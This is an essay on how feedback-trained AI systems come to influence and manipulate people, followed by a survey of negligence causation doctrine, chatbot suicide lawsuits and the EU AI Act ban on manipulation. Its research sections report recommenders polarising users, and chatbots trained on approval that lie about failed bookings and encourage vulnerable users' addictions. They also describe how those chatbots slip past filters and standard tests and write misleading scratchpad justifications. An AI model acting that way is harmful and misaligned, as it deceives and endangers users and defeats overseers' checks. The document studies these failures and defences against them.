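Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learning program to recommend 30 political articles in a row to one of five simulated users. It could choose left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles, and it earned a reward for each click. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more loyal to their own side, as some studies of social media have found.

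With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half recommending left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't usefully change.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. The most left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one, so showing him eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. If this raised his chance of clicking left-wing articles to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, the program would gain about 5 clicks over the next 15 articles.

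However, a much simpler program earned about as much. It recommended articles at random for the first ten, then recommended only the source with the most clicks per article. The company would therefore have lost little by avoiding the polarising strategy, but Q-learning learned it every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to detect such effects before release. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how those users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compared the predicted changes with "safe" ones, such as those that would follow random recommendations. A recommender scores badly if people enjoy its choices only because it has changed their tastes.

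In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. By their measure, it did 35% worse than one that considered only the next click, which in turn did 40% worse than one with a penalty for changing preferences. As in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, preferences shifted even when the recommender had no incentive to change them. However, the penalty also discourages good changes that nobody has listed as safe.

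### A chatbot trained on approval

Language models can influence people in many more ways than a list of articles can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained one to win the approval of simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests before this training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated the process with new conversations.

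| Situation | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to continue a harmful habit | Support for the habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or discourage the user from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Replies that followed a good experience of trying it | Leave out the risks |
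| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers hadn't told any model to manipulate people. The training method sampled replies at random and reinforced the ones users liked, as in the example with the two forecasts.

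Williams and colleagues designed these situations so that harmful replies would earn approval. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who tried something harmful always had a good experience. The results therefore show that training can produce harmful strategies when they earn approval, but not how often they would earn it in ordinary use.

### Targeting a small minority

Most people don't want a therapist to encourage their addiction, so the researchers also trained models on therapy conversations in which only some users rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred good advice. Even when just 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

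The update rule explains why such a small group can be enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Good advice gets approval half the time from everyone, while encouragement gets it 80% of the time from vulnerable users and 40% of the time from others. If the model has to treat everyone alike, encouragement averages only 40.8% approval, so training nearly eliminates it. If the model can tell the groups apart, each round with a vulnerable user multiplies the odds of encouraging such users by e^0.3, and after 17 of these rounds the odds exceed 148 to 1. If each round involves one random user, reaching those odds takes about 850 rounds, so the group's small size slows the learning but doesn't reverse it.

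The model needs a way to recognise vulnerable users. In the main experiment, its notes described each user's character and implied that the vulnerable ones were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. But almost any reliable clue would work. In one version, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than in the main experiment. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling somebody gullible may have made the model more careful at first.

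In another version, half the users were vulnerable, and both groups sent identical opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their later replies. It often guessed wrong. Conversations turned harmful 75% of the time with vulnerable users and 20% of the time with the others. If fewer users were vulnerable, harmful replies would lose approval more often, so the model would need better evidence before giving one. If 2% of users were vulnerable, and a harmful reply gained as much approval from a vulnerable user as it lost from anyone else, such a reply would increase approval on average only after a clue at least 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others.

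Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. The trained models usually did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. These tests contain few of the clues that trigger the behaviour. Even in a test with a perfectly realistic mix of users, harming everyone in that 2% would raise the overall rate of harm by only two percentage points.

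Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written, and rarely described a plan to exploit anyone. It had never used a scratchpad in training, so the researchers hadn't rewarded it for producing these excuses. Its written reasoning may not show how it chose its answers, so the excuses are weak evidence about its intentions.

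### When filters make manipulation subtler

An obvious safeguard is to remove harmful conversations before training on the rest. Williams and colleagues tried this using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the filter, with several sets of instructions. The filters often reduced harm, but none worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often missed this, even though it had access to the error and its instructions warned about hidden errors.

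In the therapy conversations, the filter did remove most of the clearly harmful examples, but the trained model still produced harmful replies, apparently because it had learned from borderline conversations. If users give the highest ratings to the most encouraging replies that the filter permits, training pushes the model towards more encouragement, and it can end up giving replies that the filter would have removed.

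Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy experiment, they improved the model's scores on the standard tests without making its behaviour with vulnerable users much safer. A developer who relied on the tests would have thought the problem was solved.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Approval can also mean winning against a competitor. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts. For each task, 20 simulated people chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each audience member would think, which directly teaches it a model of the recipient. Models trained with text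 feedback won slightly more contests on average.

A separate model checked the messages for problems. These were the percentages of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about products | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
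| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| False claims in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of these ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The 188.6% increase in disinformation that the paper reports is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but fewer of them contained false claims, so success with an audience doesn't always require more falsehood.

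El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training. The trained version won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated people how to appeal to real ones, but it doesn't show that lying made the pitches more appealing. Misleading claims appeared in only about 3 more pitches per 1,000, far too few to explain most of a six-point advantage. The models mainly became more persuasive in other ways, and some additional false claims were a by-product.

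All these experiments on language models use simulated people, who may be easier or harder to exploit than real ones. Williams and colleagues mostly used the same Llama model as both chatbot and user, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit quirks that the two shared. Real people also have weaknesses that a simulation may lack. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to persuade people that wrong answers were right. That supports the general mechanism, though the stakes were much lower than in therapy.

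### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in late April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

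OpenAI then selected for approval again when it decided whether to release the update. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good results with users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is important evidence from a deployed system, but it doesn't settle how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI also describes a general change in tone rather than a model that singled out vulnerable people. The company quickly withdrew the update, which supports the view that people can notice and correct such harms. But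 this behaviour was obvious to many users, and a model that behaved badly with only 2% of users might have stayed in use much longer.

### Selection without further training

Developers save many versions of a model during training and choose one to release. Williams and colleagues used the version with the highest approval, as they expected a company would. If that version also manipulates people most effectively, choosing it adds to the steering without any further change to the model.

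Companies can make similar choices with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. To have a good chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 55% approval, a company needs about 1,600 ratings of each version. For a one-point difference, it needs about 39,000 of each. That is still very few for a service like ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

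Suppose a company makes 20 versions whose true approval rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of one point. The best will typically reach about 52%. If the company makes 20 variations on the winner and repeats the process, ten rounds could add nearly 20 points, provided there is still room to improve.

Choosing the best of 20 favours common, simple traits such as flattery over elaborate plans, because it can make any trait at most 20 times as likely. Producing the one-in-a-trillion sequence of answers that disables the flood defences would take at least ten rounds of this selection, and would work only if each step towards that sequence also won approval. Gradient training can use millions of conversations, so it can select for much more complicated behaviour.

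Competition between companies also selects for advisers that keep their users. Suppose two advisers start with equal numbers of users, and one keeps 90% of them each month while the other keeps 92%. After three years, the second will have 2.2 times as many users as the first, even if neither company has run a test or changed its product. This selection is helpful if people stay because the advice is good, but it favors advisers that make users dependent if people stay because they have been discouraged from asking anyone else. El and Zou point out that the harm from misleading messages usually falls on the public, so companies have less reason to prevent them.

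### Changing what earns the reward

Collecting ratings later would prevent some of the flattery and concealment that short-term ratings reward. A traveller might approve of a false booking confirmation when she receives it, but not when she reaches the airport. However, a longer delay can also reward a system for making lasting changes in people, including in what they want. The polarising recommender gave up clicks early in the session because it could get more later. Williams and colleagues found no more harm in conversations of up to ten turns than in shorter ones, but they attributed this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

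Paid raters offer partial protection because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can't target her particular weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, as in Wen and colleagues' study.

Developers can also try to separate a learner from the results of its own actions. Krueger and colleagues did this by rotating learners through parallel copies of their environment, so that when one invested in the future, another benefited. In the small tests, this nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in most cases, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. Two other methods would go further. LawZero's consequence-invariance keeps the effects of released answers out of training, and path-specific objectives ignore any gain from changing people's preferences. But both lose some information about what people find helpful, which is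 the main reason for collecting feedback.

Whatever reward they choose, developers need to test a model with the kinds of users it was trained on, and include the notes it keeps about them. Outside evaluators would struggle to do this because they would need conversations like those in the training data, which usually only the developer has. Williams and colleagues found that other language models could reliably recognise the harmful replies they were shown from the therapy and political conversations, but often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two settings.

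## How courts and statutes separate responsible from remote causes

A company whose chatbot has learned to encourage somebody's addiction may be able to show that nobody told it to. That isn't enough to escape liability in English and American law, because negligence covers unintended harm if a careful person would have foreseen it. Courts needed this foreseeability limit long before AI, because the effects of a careless act, like those of an answer, continue indefinitely.

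### Two kinds of cause

Courts usually divide causation into two parts. The first, cause in fact, depends on whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This test is much like Lewis's simple one and has the same trouble with back-up causes. If two careless campers start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, neither fire passes the test. American courts generally hold both campers liable anyway.

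The person suing normally has to show a better than 50% chance that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is hard when a system slightly raises a risk for many people. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users of a fitness chatbot would have had a heart attack this year anyway, and its advice adds another four. For any one of the 14 victims, the chance that the chatbot caused the heart attack is only 4 in 14, or about 29%. With only statistics to rely on, all 14 could lose. Some American courts have therefore looked for evidence that a product more than doubled the risk. A particular victim may be able to use chat logs to prove what the chatbot told him, but not what he would have done without it.

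The second part is proximate cause, which English lawyers call remoteness. A court decides whether the harm is closely enough connected to the careless act for the defendant to pay for it. The traffic jam and the war three generations after the storm both pass the but-for test, so only proximate cause can exclude the war.

### Fireworks on a railway platform

In 1924, Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railway platform in New York when a man carrying a parcel ran for a moving train. One guard pulled him aboard while another pushed him from behind. He dropped the parcel, which contained fireworks, and they exploded. The shock knocked down scales at the other end of the platform, and the scales hit Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000, but New York's highest court overturned the award by four votes to three in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928).

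Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, thought the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel but hadn't wronged Palsgraf, because nothing suggested that pushing him could endanger somebody so far away. He used foreseeability to decide whether the railway owed Palsgraf a duty of care, and because he found that it didn't, he had no need to consider proximate cause.

William Andrews, dissenting, thought that careless people owe a duty to everyone, and that the hard part is deciding how far to trace the consequences. He wrote that when a boy throws a stone into a pond, "the history of that pond is altered to all eternity". Without a murder at Sarajevo, an assassination in London twenty years later might not have happened. Courts have to stop somewhere, and Andrews said of their choice: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." He would have considered how direct the connection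 was, how far apart the events were in time and space, and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The explosion was close and its effect immediate, so he would have let Palsgraf keep her damages.

Legislatures sometimes draw the line elsewhere, which supports Andrews's view that where to draw it is partly a choice. An American statute makes a railway liable to its workers if its negligence played any part in their injury, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2011 that the usual rules of proximate cause don't apply to these claims.

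### One fire, two verdicts

English courts once held careless people responsible for more of the harm they caused. In a 1921 case, dockers carelessly dropped a plank into a ship's hold. It struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the ship burned. Nobody could have expected a plank to start a fire, but the Court of Appeal held the dockers' employer liable for the whole ship because the fire followed directly from their carelessness.

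The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected this rule in *Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961). The crew of the ship Wagon Mound had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, molten metal set fire to floating cotton waste, and the wharf burned down. The trial judge found that the people responsible for the ship couldn't reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, but the Privy Council held that they didn't have to pay for the fire damage because it was a different kind of damage.

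In *Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire brought different evidence and won. The Privy Council had found the fire unforeseeable in the first case, but on the new evidence it concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and that stopping the leak would have been easy. The wharf's owners, who brought the first case, had little reason to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because they might then have had to explain why they went on welding.

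Liability also depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the kind of damage. In a case the House of Lords decided in 1963, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the resulting explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but workmen who leave lamps near children can foresee burns, and the judges thought that was enough for liability. The extent of an injury needn't be foreseeable either. Someone who carelessly hits a person whose skull is unusually thin has to pay for the whole injury. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't escape liability merely by showing that a user was more fragile than most.

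### Harm within the risk

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many American courts follow, offers another test in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. A careless person is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. In one of its examples, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because it might go off, not because it was heavy, so he isn't liable for the injury.

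A defendant isn't liable for foreseeable harm unless they were also careless. The family of the man who died in the jam could easily show that a delayed ambulance was foreseeable. But if evacuating the city saved far more people than it endangered, recommending it wasn't careless. The family would have to find another fault, such as not telling the official to keep a lane open for ambulances.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. Suppose the company could have added a warning about the jam for $10,000, and the warning would have removed a 1-in-50 chance of a death that a court values at $5 million. The expected loss was $100,000, ten times the cost of the warning, so leaving it out was careless by Hand's test.

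### When somebody else acts in between

Nearly all effects of an AI's answer depend on what someone decides to do after reading it. Courts have often treated another person's deliberate act as ending the first person's responsibility. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway carelessly spilled petrol and a man lit a match near it. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had lit the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

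This rule has exceptions. In an English case from 1948, a decorator left a client's front door unlocked when he went out, and a thief walked in. The decorator had to pay for the stolen goods because theft was the very risk he should have guarded against. Cardozo himself ruled in 1921 that someone who carelessly endangers one person may also be liable to a rescuer who chooses to help.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended the basic rule that a causal chain normally ends at a free, deliberate and informed act or an extraordinary coincidence. They denied that every causal question beyond the but-for test is a matter of policy, and argued that courts mostly follow principles people already use in everyday talk about causes. If a man drops a cigarette in dry bracken and an ordinary breeze carries the flames to a forest, he has burned down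 the forest. But if his fire is dying out when a stranger pours petrol on it, the stranger is the one who burned down the forest. And if an attacker knocks a man down just as a tree happens to fall and kill him, the attacker caused his bruises but not his death.

Hart and Honoré put persuasion, threats and lies in a separate category, as ways of giving somebody a reason to act. In the standard case, the speaker intends the listener to act on that reason. This sets steering apart, because someone who deliberately talks an official into opening a dam shares responsibility for the flood even though the official chose freely. If the speaker lied, the official's choice wasn't fully informed, so it excuses the speaker even less.

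Joel Feinberg objected that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and that the more predictable the act is, the more natural it is to say so. On his view, an adviser's makers could hardly blame the official's free choice if the adviser had predicted it almost perfectly. Richard Wright argued that only cause in fact is about causation, and that the rest of the legal test concerns who ought to be responsible. Michael Moore thinks causation weakens with distance but sees no reason why a free choice should end it, since the stranger's petrol would have done nothing without the first man's fire. These objections count against Hart and Honoré's claim to have found limits in causation itself, but less against their description of how people usually assign blame.

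The tests lead to different results when other people or odd accidents intervene. Suppose the evacuation was needless, because the adviser's makers knew that it overestimated storm surges and carelessly left the fault in place:

| Test | A man dies because the jam delays an ambulance | Burglars rob an empty house | Fireworks in an evacuee's car explode and injure another driver |
|---|---|---|---|
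| Direct consequences (the 1921 rule) | Probably liable | Probably not liable | Possibly liable |
| Foreseeable kind of harm, or harm within the risk | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable |
| Hart and Honoré's principles | Liable | Not liable, unless the makers had a duty to guard against theft | Not liable, because it was a coincidence |

None of these tests would make them liable for the war.

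### Wrongs that require intent

Liability for negligence doesn't depend on whether an effect was steered or undirected. The company could be liable for the half-metre error even though nobody chose it. A company could also escape liability for a harmful effect that helped explain why an answer was given, if that effect was too improbable for anyone to foresee.

Fraud depends on what the speaker believed. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They honestly expected to get the official consent they needed, but didn't get it. The House of Lords held that this wasn't fraud, because fraud requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true. English courts have accepted since 1963 that an honest adviser can be liable for careless statements that others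 reasonably rely on. So a false forecast could be fraudulent, negligent or neither, depending on what its author believed and how carefully they made it.

This could make fraud hard to prove against an AI company. When the storm adviser names twelve districts to a sceptical official, although it predicts that only six will flood, its statement would be fraudulent if a human made it. But the company may not know that its system makes such statements. A negligence claim avoids this problem, because an injured evacuee's family could argue that the company should have tested for them.

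Intent can also extend liability, because under the *Restatement*, someone who intentionally causes harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely. A gunman who fires from so far away that he has only a 1% chance of hitting his victim is still liable if the shot hits. This fits the view that steering is a distinct danger, since a person who aims at an unlikely harm may keep trying until it happens.

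### What courts have decided about chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional or real people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to Tech Justice Law, which supports her case, the complaint described his death as the "predictable result" of how the defendants designed and marketed the app.

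The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). At that stage, a court takes the complaint's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Florida law doesn't normally require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person. Garcia argued that control over the chatbots was enough, but the court found no legal authority for this. It relied on a broader rule that people who foreseeably create a general risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. The complaint alleged that the defendants had known of the risks, partly because Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

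The court came closest to addressing proximate cause when it considered the missing warning. A company's failure to warn can't be the proximate cause of an injury if the person suing already knew the danger or wouldn't have read the warning. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known how dangerous it was, and the court accepted this as enough for the claim to continue. A jury would still have had to decide whether her allegation was true and whether the app had caused his death.

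The court also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. A claimant can therefore blame the decision to release a system that was likely to produce defective replies, without having to show that a particular reply was defective. The court dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct wasn't outrageous enough under Florida law and wasn't directed at Garcia herself. It didn't decide whether anybody had intended to harm her son.

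It never will, because the case ended in a settlement. In January, Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had settled Garcia's case and four others, on terms that weren't yet available. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) quotes the parties' request to pause the case while they completed the paperwork. Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

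### Raine and the later suits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about methods. OpenAI replied that the harm resulted "directly and proximately" from his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). It also claimed that he had thought about suicide since he was 11 and that other people had ignored his requests for help.

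These arguments use several of the older limits. His earlier suicidal thoughts bear on whether he would have died anyway, and the alleged misuse is an intervening act by the victim himself. The claim that his use was unforeseeable looks weaker, because OpenAI's terms already prohibited asking for advice about suicide, which implies that the company had foreseen it. The prohibition may still count as a precaution, but probably not a sufficient one if the system answered anyway.

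A California court has since brought Raine's case together with others. The original request covered eight cases, according to the court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of those eight were about deaths and four of them accused OpenAI of breaking California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide. That law requires intent, so these claims would be harder to prove than ordinary negligence if nobody at the company meant to encourage suicide.

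Coordinating the cases didn't decide any of these points. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* noted early in 2026 that the court in Raine hadn't resolved duty, defect or causation. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) still described whether ChatGPT was a product or a service as an open question. Families kept suing, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases in October.

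Recovering damages is harder when the victim never used the chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let the suit over his death continue alongside a state suit over hers, partly because causing one death isn't necessarily the same as causing the other. To recover under Cardozo's approach, Adams's estate would have to show that people close to a deluded user were foreseeably in danger. It would also have to answer the argument that her son's act broke the chain of causation.

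Mass shootings raise the same issue on a larger scale. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what the man who attacked Florida State University in 2025 was planning. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company, in suits over a shooting in Canada, objected to having the same duty as psychotherapists to warn the authorities about credible threats. California's highest court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten.

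| Case | What the court has decided | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Her allegations, if true, supported claims for negligence and defective design | Whether the app caused her son's death (settled) |
| Raine and the coordinated cases | They should proceed together | Duty, defect and causation |
| Soelberg | The federal and state suits can both continue | Whether ChatGPT caused either death |
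| Florida State University | No ruling yet on OpenAI's latest request for dismissal, which Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* in late November | Duty, foreseeability and causation |

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims it discusses will depend on causation and the facts of each case. The rulings so far give little guidance on these questions because they concern what the families alleged rather than what they proved.

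### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act regulates some forms of influence before anyone sues. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs their ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must be one that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm.

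In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission explains that the ban can cover an AI system that has the effect of distorting people's behavior, even if nobody intended it. For example, a well-being chatbot might encourage users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If some users could reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer heart attacks, and the provider took no suitable precautions, the ban could apply even though the provider only wanted to make people healthier.

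The Commission thinks the words "purposefully manipulative" also cover techniques that a system learns without any human intending it, although they seem to require intent. A system might copy these techniques from its training data, or learn them because people rate them well, as the therapy chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments did. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" doesn't count as a purposefully manipulative technique, provided the company has taken precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm.

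The distinction between learned and incidental manipulation is close to the one between steering and undirected influence, because when ratings reward manipulation, training keeps it for its effect on people. The match isn't exact, because a system that merely copies manipulative text may not have learned to do so for any effect. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A company that breaches the article risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

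### Whose foresight counts

The Commission allows the manipulative objective to belong to the provider, the company using the system, or the system itself. But its foreseeability test covers only what the provider or the company using the system could reasonably have foreseen. For example, a provider may be unable to foresee that somebody will become depressed because of events in his private life. Yet a chatbot that talks to him every day may have detailed information about those events, and may predict his response better than anyone at the provider could.

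If courts consider only what a company's staff could have predicted unaided, companies will escape liability for harms that only their systems could have predicted, and staff will have a reason not to ask the systems about such harms. But courts would go too far if they treated every prediction a system could make as the company's knowledge, since a network may contain information that nobody knows how to extract. Companies are generally responsible for what their employees learn at work, but an employee can report a danger to a manager, while a chatbot may have no way to do so unless its makers provide one.

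Courts would do better to ask what the company could have learned from its system at a reasonable cost. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, the court judged the risk by what a competent ship's engineer would have known, and courts could similarly expect an AI company to use the forecasting tools it sells. Hand's formula suggests how hard the company should look. Suppose checking an answer for danger costs a tenth of a cent, and the check would prevent $50,000 of harm in one answer out of a million. The expected saving is then five cents per answer, fifty times the cost of the check.

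LawZero's scaffold would make such a check before releasing each answer, and its estimates could become evidence in court. If the predictor estimated a risk above the permitted limit and the company released the answer anyway, the company could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. If the estimate was low, the family would have to show that the company should have known the estimate was unreliable. A company that made no estimate would have none to be used against it, but it might still lose if the family could show that asking its own system one question would have revealed the danger.
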